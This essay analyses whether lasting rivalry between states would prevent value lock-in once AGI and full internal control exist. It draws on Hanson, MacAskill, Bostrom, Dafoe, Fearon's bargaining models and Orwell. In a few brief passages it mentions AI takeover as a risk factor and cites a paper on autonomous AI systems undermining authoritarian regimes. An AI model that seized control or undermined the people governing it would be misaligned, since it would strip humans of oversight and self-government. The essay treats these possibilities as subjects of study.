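MacAskill had already argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that whoever took over the world with ageless AGI systems might rule it for as long as civilisation lasted. Hanson reviewed the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and argued that immortality was nowhere near enough for lock-in. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots".

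*Will World Government Rot?*, which Hanson published on Overcoming Bias a year earlier, had described this kind of decay. As programmers add features to a large software system and adapt it to new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and each change makes the next one harder. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but programmers eventually discard and rewrite almost every large system. Laws become tangled in a similar way, and Hanson suspects that empires do too. If a world government decayed like this and fell apart, rivalry would return.

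Restoring AI systems from perfect copies would undo changes in them, but the decay Hanson describes comes from adapting to a changing world, and a restored system would have to adapt all over again. The objection is therefore strongest against a government that still faces new technology. It is much weaker against one that has reached technological maturity or banned further invention, because an unaltered program running on unaltered hardware has little to adapt to.

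Decay may also do less harm to a government without competitors. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. A world government could survive slow growth. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that even a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily without outside threats.

Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt* comes even closer to MacAskill's position. He thinks a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but one might last if it used futarchy, his proposed system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets indicate which policies would achieve them. If given the goal of preserving itself, such a government might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising.

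Hanson also doubted that anyone could take over the world. Only one scenario in the book seemed to him even remotely capable of producing a takeover: a single AI system improves itself so fast that it soon surpasses the rest of humanity combined. He is sceptical of that scenario. Whether a lead in AI could grow that large is a separate question about economic growth. MacAskill's more recent account relies less on a sudden leap, because escape velocity works gradually and a binding treaty requires no takeover.

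To avoid locking in bad values, MacAskill's book recommends a long period of reflection before any irreversible choice, and international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to restrain competition in this way could itself lock in values, and would probably make them converge much faster than competition would. MacAskill had acknowledged part of the problem as the "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that only approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. That could keep values open, but only if whoever ran the institution continued to respect the votes.

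If Hanson is right about this, rivalry is more likely to end, because people who fear a permanent tyranny would have a reason to build an authority that could become one. Karnofsky thinks a truly dynamic future might need deliberate measures to enforce diversity, which raises the same problem, because somebody would need the power to enforce them.

Hanson's last objection is that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* treats aliens as the main exception to its argument, since they could be stronger than any government from Earth at first contact. Assadi credits Finnveden with the observation that the problem of competition would return at every such meeting.

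A billion years without rivals would still count as lock-in for most purposes. Even after meeting a rival, a government could stay unchanged if nobody could attack occupied territory. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should put each small cluster of galaxies out of reach of all the others, and a government that controlled one of these clusters by then would never meet a rival again.

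### Putting a number on continued competition

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and offers a way to estimate how likely that is. The historical model is the rise of agriculture. Farming could feed more people on the same land, so farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished.

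Assadi thinks that it is difficult to see how the world could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence. If it couldn't, then:

P(competition decides the future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If these three probabilities are 60%, 50% and 70%, the chance that competition decides the future is at least 21%. To get the product below 1%, a person could be 99% sure of a world government, or could think that each of the three developments had about an 80% chance of appearing even if the others had not. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but uses the inequality to argue that only someone very confident about the future can dismiss continued competition.

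The later probabilities depend heavily on why no world government formed. Whatever prevented one might also stop states from coordinating. If the cause was mutual hatred, the second probability might be 80%, which would raise the product to about 34%. If the cause was instead that defence was already strong enough to prevent conquest, the third probability would be lower, and at 40% it would bring the product back down to 19%.

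These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying the result by the chance of avoiding both extinction and an AI takeover, so a combined 10% risk would reduce 21% to about 19%. The figures also leave out the possibility that a world government might allow harmful competition to continue, or might fall apart, which would make the true chance higher than the product.

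Karnofsky's combinations of weaker measures are a bigger problem, because they could make the true chance lower than the product, which would then no longer be a minimum. For example, fairly good defences and a fairly reliable truce might together end rivalry, although neither would count as strong alone.

The inequality also doesn't specify a time, so "no world government" could mean that none ever forms or that none exists at a particular time. If the chance of one forming stays at 0.1% a year, the probability that none ever forms approaches zero. But if world governments also break down at a rate of 0.01% a year, the probability that none exists at a given time eventually settles at about 9%.

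## Would lasting rivalry change a society's values or only its methods?

Suppose that rivalry between states never ends, because no state conquers all the others, no treaty lasts, and no defence is strong enough for a government to ignore its neighbours. Every government will then have to keep up with foreign weapons and factories, but it might not have to change its goals. A regime devoted to the glory of one family could replace its spears with rifles, and later its rifles with drones, while still serving that family.

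Some writers think that competition eventually removes any value that weakens a state, so the surviving states all want much the same things. Others think that a ruler served by obedient machines could keep the same goals even while changing every method.

### How competition can change what people value

Farming, the model for Assadi's *evolutionary future*, spread without anyone deciding it should. When the more numerous farmers wanted foragers' land, the foragers had to move away, die or start farming. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

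An evolutionary future doesn't have to be bad. If the great powers negotiate a compromise that leaves each of them half satisfied, the result isn't an evolutionary future, because they chose it.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government, and that people who had valued equality probably came to accept hierarchy. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that the changes in values largely followed the changes in technology and economics. For example, a new approval of slavery or indifference to disease did not cause foragers to settle down. Garfinkel guesses that without technological and economic change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much.

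That is an intuition and hasn't been measured, but the order of events matters. If new methods tend to bring new values with them, a government can't copy its rivals' methods and assume that nothing else will change. A government with full internal control might be able to prevent the other changes, for example by adopting irrigation and forbidding landlords, but this would fail if irrigation only worked when landlords ran it.

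In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, argues that competition can erode what people value, a process he calls *value erosion*. Developers racing to build AI have a reason to skimp on safety, because a careful developer may lose to a careless one. The same reasoning applies to anything people care about that reduces competitive performance. Global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free from monopoly.

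Historians who dislike this kind of argument sometimes say that technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes this image from the historian Alex Roland and applies it to AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe accepts the image but adds that military and economic competition forces people through the door. Any community can ignore an invention for a while, but once another community gains an advantage from it, the first has to adopt it or lose resources.

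Dafoe's example is British electricity, as described by the historian Thomas Hughes. Localities used to run their own power stations, which suited British ideas about democracy. In Dafoe's account, war made the extra cost of this arrangement excessive, so Britain gave up some local control and adopted a national grid, even though it did not lose the war.

Rivalry can evidently leave even very important beliefs unchanged, at least for many centuries, if neither side's beliefs make it much weaker. As bgarfinkel points out, Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. States in the two regions fought each other and copied each other's weapons for much of that time.

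### A world of tireless workers

Karnofsky uses the term *predictable competitive dynamics* for a future where rivalry fills the galaxy with the hardest workers and best fighters, beings who may do little except strive for resources. Karnofsky distinguishes this from a world where governments lock in whatever they like, and from "true dynamism", where important events remain unpredictable.

Karnofsky sees a version of this future in Hanson's critique, in which the population grows until almost everyone must work constantly to survive. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains why digital people might end up living like that. Average incomes are high today because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Population growth has been slow enough for this because people want fewer children than they could support and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Digital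 people could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be ready to work.

If an economy doubled every year and its population doubled every month, average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level within a year. In practice, copying would slow before then, once the copies could barely pay for the computers they ran on.

A government with full internal control could limit the copying of its digital citizens and keep them comfortable, but their comfort would make it weaker. If they took half their time off, it would get half as much work from the same computers as a neighbour whose citizens never stopped. The neighbour could use the extra work to build weapons.

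In one of Bostrom's scenarios, beings who enjoy humour, friendship and sport lose out to beings who do repetitive work without a break. In another, digital people hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decision-making. Anyone who still does these things personally is like a hobbyist knitting cardigans, and is less efficient than those who outsource everything. The resulting society might be rich and technologically advanced but contain no conscious beings.

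Play and art might survive if they showed off useful abilities, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. Bostrom doubts they would survive this way, because advanced beings could hire auditors to inspect their abilities directly, much as banks already rely more on a borrower's accounts than on an expensive watch.

A group can also lose a competition without dying out. If two groups start out equal and one stays the same size while the other grows a thousandfold, the smaller group's share of the world falls from a half to about 0.1%, though nobody has taken anything from it. A state that falls this far behind is unlikely to be left alone if its rivals can attack it. Bostrom questions whether the less competitive group could stop its rivals from seizing its property in the long run.

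Bostrom argues only that past progress is a poor reason to trust unguided evolution, and doesn't predict either scenario. The scenarios depend heavily on what turns out to be efficient. If the best engineers are curious and need time off, competition would favour both.

### Why technological maturity matters

Competition doesn't seem to control the modern world this tightly. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make these countries more competitive. Competition has less hold on them partly because they are rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency. Technology also changes quickly, so the practices that make a state strong in one generation may be useless in the next, before selection can spread them.

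Suppose that states with some useful trait hold 1% of the world's power, and that the ratio of their power to everyone else's grows by a fixed percentage each year. If nothing else changes, they will eventually hold almost all of it, but this can take a very long time.

| Yearly advantage | Share after 50 years | Years to go from 1% to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% | about 920 |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | about 9,200 |
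| 0.01% | 1.005% | about 92,000 |

If a new invention removed the advantage after fifty years, selection would hardly have begun. At technological maturity there would be no more such inventions, so even a small advantage could last long enough for selection to have its full effect. Economic growth would stop at some point, but states could still take territory from each other in wars.

Rivalry could therefore go on forever without changing the dominant values. Assadi describes an equilibrium in which one set of practices stays dominant indefinitely because no further technological revolution makes another set better. States might keep conquering each other and replacing each other's rulers, but each winner would be much like the loser.

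Bostrom similarly argues that if technology and social organisation froze in their present state, people would probably evolve to want descendants for their own sake, or to dislike contraception. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. Ten thousand people who kept up that birth rate, with no early deaths and nobody leaving, would outnumber today's world population within ten generations.

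Full internal control would limit selection between states, because governments that prevent all change don't produce new kinds of state, but it would not stop selection altogether. Bostrom argues that preventing new variants doesn't help if some of the original population already want to multiply as much as possible, because they will take over anyway. Similarly, if one of twenty unchanging states valued expansion above all, competition could favour it. But competition could select only among those twenty, so the result would depend on which governments happened to exist when change stopped. That makes the outcome less predictable than Karnofsky suggests.

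Selection might also never settle on one strategy. For example, a state built for surprise attack might beat one that puts everything into economic growth, the growing state might eventually outspend one that relies on fortresses, and the fortresses might hold against surprise attack. Each strategy would become vulnerable once it was common, so none would stay dominant. This cycle could continue after technological maturity, but it would keep changing values only if each strategy needed different ones. Otherwise, the same regimes could switch between strategies and keep their values.

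### How a state could keep its goals

Values affect how well people do their jobs. A pacifist makes a poor general, and someone who has renounced wealth probably won't build a great steel company. AI systems might not have this limitation. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the possibility that they will be equally good at pursuing instrumental goals whatever their terminal goals are. A system pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. A theocracy and a republic with opposite aims might both need the same missile. If their AI engineers could design it equally well, neither state would be at a disadvantage in missile design because of its values.

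Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list this as one of four conditions that together might stabilise the world's values by default. The others are technological maturity, human immortality, and a stable way to align AI systems with any goal using few resources. They call the combination "not very unlikely", but they don't try to show that it will happen.

Once technology is mature, no new invention can favour new values, so values would tend to become fixed whether or not they affect a state's strength. If they do affect it, the values that last should be those that help states win wars. Otherwise, they should be whatever values states had when change stopped, which could be almost anything.

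Even if AI served every goal equally well, some goals would require more resources than others. A government that wants to build cathedrals needs stone and labour that it could have used for factories. Assadi credits Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013) with an argument that a government that cares about the distant future can compete as hard as anyone now and build its cathedrals once it is safe.

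Suppose a state spends a tenth of its output on cathedrals from the start, and so grows at 2.7% a year instead of 3%. After 500 years, a rival that began at the same size and spent nothing on cathedrals would be 4.3 times as large. But a state that planned to build cathedrals later would be as large as one that cared only about conquest, because its long-term goal would not have slowed its growth.

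History has mostly looked different. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) reports Christiano's explanation, which is that animals and people tend to act on short-term drives. Those who want to help others do so straight away, while those who want power pursue it and soon hold most of it. Better planners would seek power first, whatever they wanted it for. On this view, selection favours patience rather than selfishness, just as patient investors end up with most of the money. A ruler who expects to live forever has an obvious reason to be patient.

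Tomasik thinks this argument makes it plausible that altruism won't disappear, but doubts that patient altruists will outcompete others. Companies, rich people and armed forces already plan strategically, and it is hard to see how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone displace them. Selfish people would also care about the distant future if they expected to be alive in it. Tomasik also expects the values of 2500 to differ greatly from today's, because values drift even when selection is weak.

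To keep its values, though, a state only has to keep up with selfish rivals, not beat them. So Tomasik's doubts about altruists are a reason to expect a mixture of values, in which each government could still keep its own. Drift would be a more serious problem for an ordinary society, but a government with full internal control can by assumption prevent it.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes the waiting will end. Assadi imagines groups that compete hard until a strong advantage for defence makes them safe. If rivalry never ends, the state that wants cathedrals always has a reason to build another factory first. It might keep its plans for a million years while its territory looked exactly like that of a state that cared only about conquest. Its values would survive as instructions in a computer but have very little effect on how anyone lived. To act on them, it would need to be safe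 even while somewhat weaker than its rivals.

### Orwell's three superstates

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a permanent war that keeps every regime in place. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight over a disputed zone that includes much of Africa and southern Asia. They sometimes change alliances, but none of them can lose. A forbidden book in the novel explains that the rulers need the war because it uses up goods that would otherwise make ordinary people comfortable and educated, and such people would soon see no reason to obey a small ruling class.

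If such a world could last, rivalry would protect rulers from change at home. The novel makes it last by assuming that conquest is impossible, that the rulers tacitly cooperate, and that nobody invents a decisive weapon.

Geography is the main barrier to conquest. Vast land protects Eurasia and two oceans protect Oceania, while Eastasia relies on its large and hard-working population. Even two superstates together could not conquer the third. This keeps the system stable, but it also removes most of the competition. According to the forbidden book, efficiency, even military efficiency, is no longer needed. Hanson's argument that frozen societies fall behind and lose does not apply where falling behind is harmless.

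The rulers also pass up territory they could take. Eurasia could easily conquer the British Isles, which belong to Oceania, but it would then have to absorb millions of foreigners. Each regime tells its people that foreigners are monsters, and contact would show them that this is false. The rulers have also stopped using atomic bombs, without any formal agreement, because a few more would destroy organised society and their own power.

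The three regimes still look for a decisive weapon, but they never find one. Science depends on free thought, which the Party in Oceania can't tolerate, so research has almost stopped except for work on war and surveillance. The assumption that the search always fails is a convenient one. If each regime had only a 0.1% chance of finding a decisive weapon in any year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed within a thousand years.

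These assumptions fit together because Orwell's rulers fear prosperous subjects, foreigners and independent scientists. A government with full internal control has no reason to fear any of them. It could let its people be comfortable, absorb a conquered population without risk, and leave research to machines that never question the regime. It would therefore have less use for a sham war and more reason to fight to win.

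A stalemate like Orwell's is more believable at technological maturity, when no important inventions remain and so nobody can invent a decisive weapon. It would also require that mature technology favour defence, or that the rulers find some other reason to cooperate. Defence or cooperation would then keep the regimes in place without the war.

The novel also doesn't settle whether rivalry changes values. The three official philosophies have different names but are barely distinguishable, and life is much the same under all of them. Rivalry may have made the regimes' values alike, or it may have preserved values that were already similar.

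### When a state no longer needs its people

Many governments value their citizens' welfare, or at least act as if they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this depends partly on governments needing their citizens. People influence institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary. Workers have received around 60% of US national output for more than a century, and the economy could not run without them.

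If AI did the work, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this worse. A company or government that insisted on keeping humans in charge would be slower and more expensive to run, and rivals that didn't would eventually displace it. This could happen without any AI system rebelling.

Applied to states, the argument undercuts Kant's hope that the danger of war would moderate despotism. If machines produce the wealth that a ruler needs for war, the ruler has less reason to leave people free, and a harsher rival could spend on its army what this ruler spends on feeding citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that non-democratic regimes could become more stable and powerful if AI systems that obey a dictator perform key state functions.

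*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such governments to oil-funded states, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says that most people in oil-funded states live in abject poverty because their rulers don't depend on their work. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide citizens with health care, education and many public jobs. Oil money seems to free rulers from needing taxpayers' consent more reliably than it makes them stingy. But some of this spending is probably meant to keep people quiet, and a government with full internal control wouldn't need to pay for that.

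States might be able to keep their citizens comfortable and still compete, because the cost could become very small relative to the economy. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy today. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and people consumed the same amount, that share would fall to 0.07%. If they consumed ten times as much, it would be 0.7%. A rival that let its own people starve would therefore gain less than 1% in resources, which would rarely decide a war.

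People might have to give up more if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as Kulveit and colleagues think could happen. A wheat field would become very expensive if it could hold solar panels for a data centre. People can't put off eating until the competition is over, as they could with building cathedrals.

Jedlička objects that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People in it appear to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in past technological upheavals they have organised and fought back. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Many of these states rely on economic growth to justify their rule, but AI-driven growth would leave them with many redundant, disaffected citizens and with autonomous AI systems that might undermine the regime.

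A government with full internal control faces no rebellious citizens or disobedient machines, so neither objection applies to it. Both objections matter a great deal before a government gains that control. If people successfully resist while governments still need them, the governments that later gain full control may have better values to preserve.

### How much strength would still depend on values

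Automation would remove some of the ways in which values make a state stronger or weaker, but not all of them.

| How a value can weaken a state | Example | If machines do the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People do some jobs badly or refuse them | Pacifists avoid weapons research | Mostly disappears if AI serves every goal equally well |
| The government spends resources on it now | It feeds citizens who don't work | Continues, but may be a tiny share of a rich economy |
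| The government rules out useful methods | It won't threaten to destroy cities | Continues |
| The government limits what its AI systems may consider | It bans philosophy that might change their goals | Continues, and may slow research |

The condition in *AGI and Lock-in* mainly concerns the first row. Two governments with equally capable AI generals could still fight differently because one had forbidden its general to attack civilians. The more scrupulous government might also make larger concessions to avoid a war because it would care more about the people who would die, so its values would weaken its bargaining position even if its weapons were just as good.

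Researchers could test part of this by giving copies of one AI system different goals, setting them the same economic and military tasks, and comparing the results. If the copies performed equally well, that would support the idea that states can keep their values while they update their methods. The experiments would have to include tasks where the most effective plan conflicted with some of the goals, because values are most likely to hurt performance in those cases.

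How much a small difference in performance matters depends on whether it accumulates. With an advantage of 0.01% a year, selection would take about 92,000 years, which is short compared with the millions or billions of years for which a society might be locked in. A state that is permanently 1% weaker than its neighbours can keep its values if those neighbours never take its territory, but if it loses a little land in each war and enters the next one weaker, it will eventually have to give up those values or disappear.

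## How the threat of attack changes a society without a war

A state can also lose territory, money or independence without fighting if it gives in to a threat. Whether threats could keep societies changing, as Karnofsky suggests, depends on what makes a state give in.

### What each side will accept

Whatever border two states end up with after a war, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and saving the lives and money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) turns this observation into a simple model of two states that bargain while either can attack.

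Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*, whoever wins. On average, war would leave them with:

- A: 100*p* − *a*
- B: 100(1 − *p*) − *b*

A prefers a peaceful share *x* to war if *x* is more than 100*p* − *a*. B keeps 100 − *x*, which is better for B than war if *x* is less than 100*p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer peace when

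100*p* − *a* < *x* < 100*p* + *b*

These settlements make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so as long as fighting costs something, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war. If *p* is 0.5 and each side's costs are 10, both prefer any share for A between 40 and 60 to war. Where they settle depends on who is better at bargaining. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A will ask for almost 60.

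In this model, the size of each state's losses from war depends partly on how much it wants the territory. If a state cares little about the territory, its losses are high relative to what it could win, even if few of its soldiers would die.

The model also assumes that neither ruler enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Frozen societies might quarrel over things that are hard to divide, such as who rules or which religion is official. Fearon gives the example of the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but nobody would have accepted that. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that rivals could also avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, weighted by each side's chance of winning. However, the loser might ignore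 the result.

### When a settlement has to change

Now suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The bargaining range moves to between 70 and 90. If the two had split the territory evenly, A has 50 but could expect 70 from a war. B has to give up at least 20, and perhaps as much as 40, to avoid a war.

A smaller shift may change nothing. If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.55, war would bring A 45 on average, less than the 50 it already has. A could threaten to attack, but B would have no reason to believe the threat.

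| Situation | Range for A's share | What happens to an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 0.5, costs of 10 each | 40 to 60 | It stands |
| *p* = 0.55, costs of 10 each | 45 to 65 | It stands |
| *p* = 0.8, costs of 10 each | 70 to 90 | A must get at least 20 more |
| *p* = 0.55, costs of 2 each | 53 to 57 | A must get at least 3 more |
| *p* = 0.8, costs of 60 each | 20 to 100 | It stands |

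Even a small change in power upsets a settlement when war would do little harm, but power hardly matters when war would be ruinous. If everything in dispute is worth 100 and state A would lose 60 by fighting, even certain victory would leave A with only 40. A would therefore never fight to overturn an even split, which gives it 50. Nuclear weapons probably protect some borders by making war this harmful. Full internal control might have the opposite effect, since a ruler with machine soldiers and no need to please the public could lose fairly little by going to war.

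New information can have the same effect as new weapons. If both sides thought the odds were even, and a missile test then convinced them that A would win 70% of the time, the range would move to between 60 and 80. Repeating the test would not move the range again, because B would already know what it showed.

A settlement between two states can last indefinitely if their power, their information and what each would lose by fighting stay the same. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) analyses a game in which two states exchange offers while the balance of power stays fixed. In this game, the chance of war is zero when each state's share of the benefits is close to what it could expect from fighting, and it generally rises as the mismatch grows. The states don't have to be equally strong, so one with a tenth of the power can live safely with a tenth of the territory.

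Threats therefore keep changing societies only if something keeps shifting the balance of power. Uneven economic growth and the development of new weapons do this today, but both would presumably end at technological maturity.

Alliances could keep shifting even then. Suppose three equally strong states, A, B and C, have 100 units of resources each, and any two could defeat the third. A and B could agree to seize C's share and have 150 each. C could save itself by offering A 160 and keeping 140, which would leave B with nothing. B would then gain by offering C more than 140. However they divide the 300 units, some pair could do better by joining forces against the third. In practice the damage from a war and the fear of being the next victim might hold them back, but shifting alliances are a source of change that requires at least three powers.

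### When giving way makes a state weaker

Territory supplies soldiers and factories, so conceding it can shift the balance of power and lead to further demands. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this process. In the model, the outcome depends mainly on how much gaining territory improves a state's chance of winning a war.

Suppose a state with 60% of the territory would win a war against its neighbour only 55% of the time. The neighbour holds 40% of the territory but would win 45% of the time, so it can demand more land if the losses from war are small compared with the land's long-run value. The border moves towards an even split and stops there. But if the larger state would win 70% of the time, it can demand more land. With 70% of the territory it might win 90% of the time, and it can keep demanding land until its neighbour has almost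 nothing left.

In the middle case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. In Fearon's model, a state that can make take-it-or-leave-it demands then takes the same small slice every period, and each slice is too small for the victim to fight over. If a war would do the victim damage worth a tenth of everything at stake, and both states value each year 5% less than the one before, the slice is 0.5% of the territory a year. A victim that began with half the territory would lose all of it in a century.

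The slices shrink as rulers become more patient, because a patient victim cares more about later demands. If both states valued each year only 0.1% less than the one before, as states with ageless rulers might well do, absorbing the same state would take about 5,000 years.

This kind of bargaining can cause great changes without any new invention, but it ends when the border stabilizes or one of the states is gone or nearly gone.

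### Why threats sometimes end in war

Even if there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, states often fight because they disagree about who would win. If A and B would each lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and both think they have a 70% chance of victory, each will insist on at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy them both.

They may also misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose the odds are even and A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 30. A can safely ask for 60, or ask for 80 and risk war if B's losses would be low. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's losses would be high, asking for 80 brings an average of 64 (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40). Since that is more than 60, A will take the gamble, although it has a 40% chance of causing a war.

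B could tell A that its costs are low, but it would want A to believe this even if it were false. Fearon shows that announcements that cost nothing leave the risk of war unchanged in this model. B can make its claim more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising its army, but that may make war more likely.

A state can also lose a military advantage by proving to a rival that it has one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's improvements, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

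A government with full internal control would make this problem worse, because it could keep secrets exceptionally well. Its rivals could not learn about its army from newspapers or defectors, and would have little reason to trust what it told them. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a state prove its strength without revealing its plans, but adds that new technology might help deception instead.

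*War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like these are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, a long history of threats will probably include some wars, even if almost every crisis ends peacefully.

### When a declining state prefers to fight now

States can also fight when they know each other's strength exactly. In the earlier example, B gave up at least 20 after A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8. But if B had foreseen the shift, it might have attacked first, because war at even odds was worth 40 to B, and after the shift B could keep at most 30.

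War at even odds is worth only 40 to each side, so both would do better with a lasting deal that gave A 55 and B 45. But once A is stronger, it can expect 70 from a war, and nothing will stop it from demanding more than 55. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its position improves.

Powell gives a general condition for such a war. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy, and *s* the increase in A's chance of winning. If the shift happens in one step and B cares enough about the future, B will fight now when

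*s*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.20, so B attacks. If war would destroy only a tenth, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the rise would have to exceed 50 points, which is impossible when the odds start out even. The condition assumes that B would get the best terms available after the shift. If B expects to bargain badly, it may attack over a smaller shift.

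Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, even if it never invaded Germany. They could not have relied much on a Russian promise of restraint, since Russia could easily have broken it later. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the war on its own, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

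A ruler who expects to live forever might be especially likely to start this kind of war. Suppose A's rise from 0.5 to 0.8 takes thirty years, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If both rulers value each year 5% less than the one before, those thirty years make up about 79% of the value B places on the future, which leaves plenty of room for a peaceful deal. If they value each year only 0.1% less, the thirty years make up about 3%. Even if A took nothing until its rise was complete, B could then expect only about 38% of the prize, compared with 40% from attacking at once.

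Hanson argues that frozen societies grow more slowly. A frozen state that is falling behind is in B's position. It could loosen its controls or make repeated concessions, but it could also attack while it still had a good chance of winning.

A frozen state might also use its remaining strength to hold its rival back. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or limit the sources of its new power, because this may save it from attack. In classical European diplomacy, states often expected a neighbour that gained territory to let them gain some too. The frozen state could similarly demand that its neighbour stop weapons research or limit its growth. If the neighbour agreed, the threat of war would have made the world more static, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky's argument requires.

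Even when the balance of power stays fixed, a settlement can also break down because it costs too much to guard. Powell adds the cost of armies to the bargaining model and finds that very patient states may prefer one war to endless spending on deterrence. Suppose two equal states each spend a tenth of their output on their forces. If war would permanently destroy less than a tenth of their combined output, at least one of them would do better to fight.

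In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The threat of attack can therefore increase a government's control over its people, even if nobody attacks.

### What a threat can extract from a controlled society

The model treats every concession as a share of 100, but some concessions would change a frozen society far more than others.

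| Demand | What the ruler gives up | Effect on the society that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Land and the people on it | Little, unless the land was essential |
| Tribute | Part of each year's output | Less to spend, under the same rules |
| Open trade | Some control over goods and contacts | Small if traders stay in closed ports, large if they meet citizens |
| Disarmament | The means to resist the next demand | Little at first, but later demands may be harder to refuse |
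| Inspection | Secrecy | Foreigners gain access, and might use it to interfere |
| A new regime or doctrine | Power, or the values the ruler wanted to preserve | The internal order changes |

Giving up territory or paying tribute mostly moves resources from one ruler to another. This matters a lot to the people who change rulers, but the rest of the society can keep its government and official religion. Accepting a new regime or doctrine changes the features that Karnofsky's definition of lock-in is about. Accepting trade or inspection might or might not change them. Open trade brings ideas as well as goods into an ordinary society, as it did in Japan after 1853, but a government with full internal control might let in the goods and keep out the ideas.

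A ruler would most strongly resist changes to the internal order, because the ruler might lose everything even if the country did well. Powell models this as a conflict between a ruling group and its domestic rivals. Suppose the ruling group enjoys 90% of the country's wealth while in power and 10% after losing it. A war has even odds and would reduce the prize from 100 to 80, and victory would guarantee that the group stays in power. Fighting is then worth 36 to the group (half of 90% of 80).

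Now suppose a foreign state demands reforms that would give the group an even chance of losing power. On average, the group would enjoy half of whatever the country kept, so the country would have to keep 72 for the deal to be as good for the group as war. But the foreign state would rather fight than leave the country more than 60. They go to war, although both countries would prefer some settlements to war if each cared only about its total wealth.

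A government with full internal control wouldn't face this problem over tribute or territory, since by assumption conceding them couldn't lead to a coup. It might therefore give up resources more readily than an ordinary government, which has to worry about angry generals and nationalist crowds. The problem would return if the foreign state demanded some control over the society.

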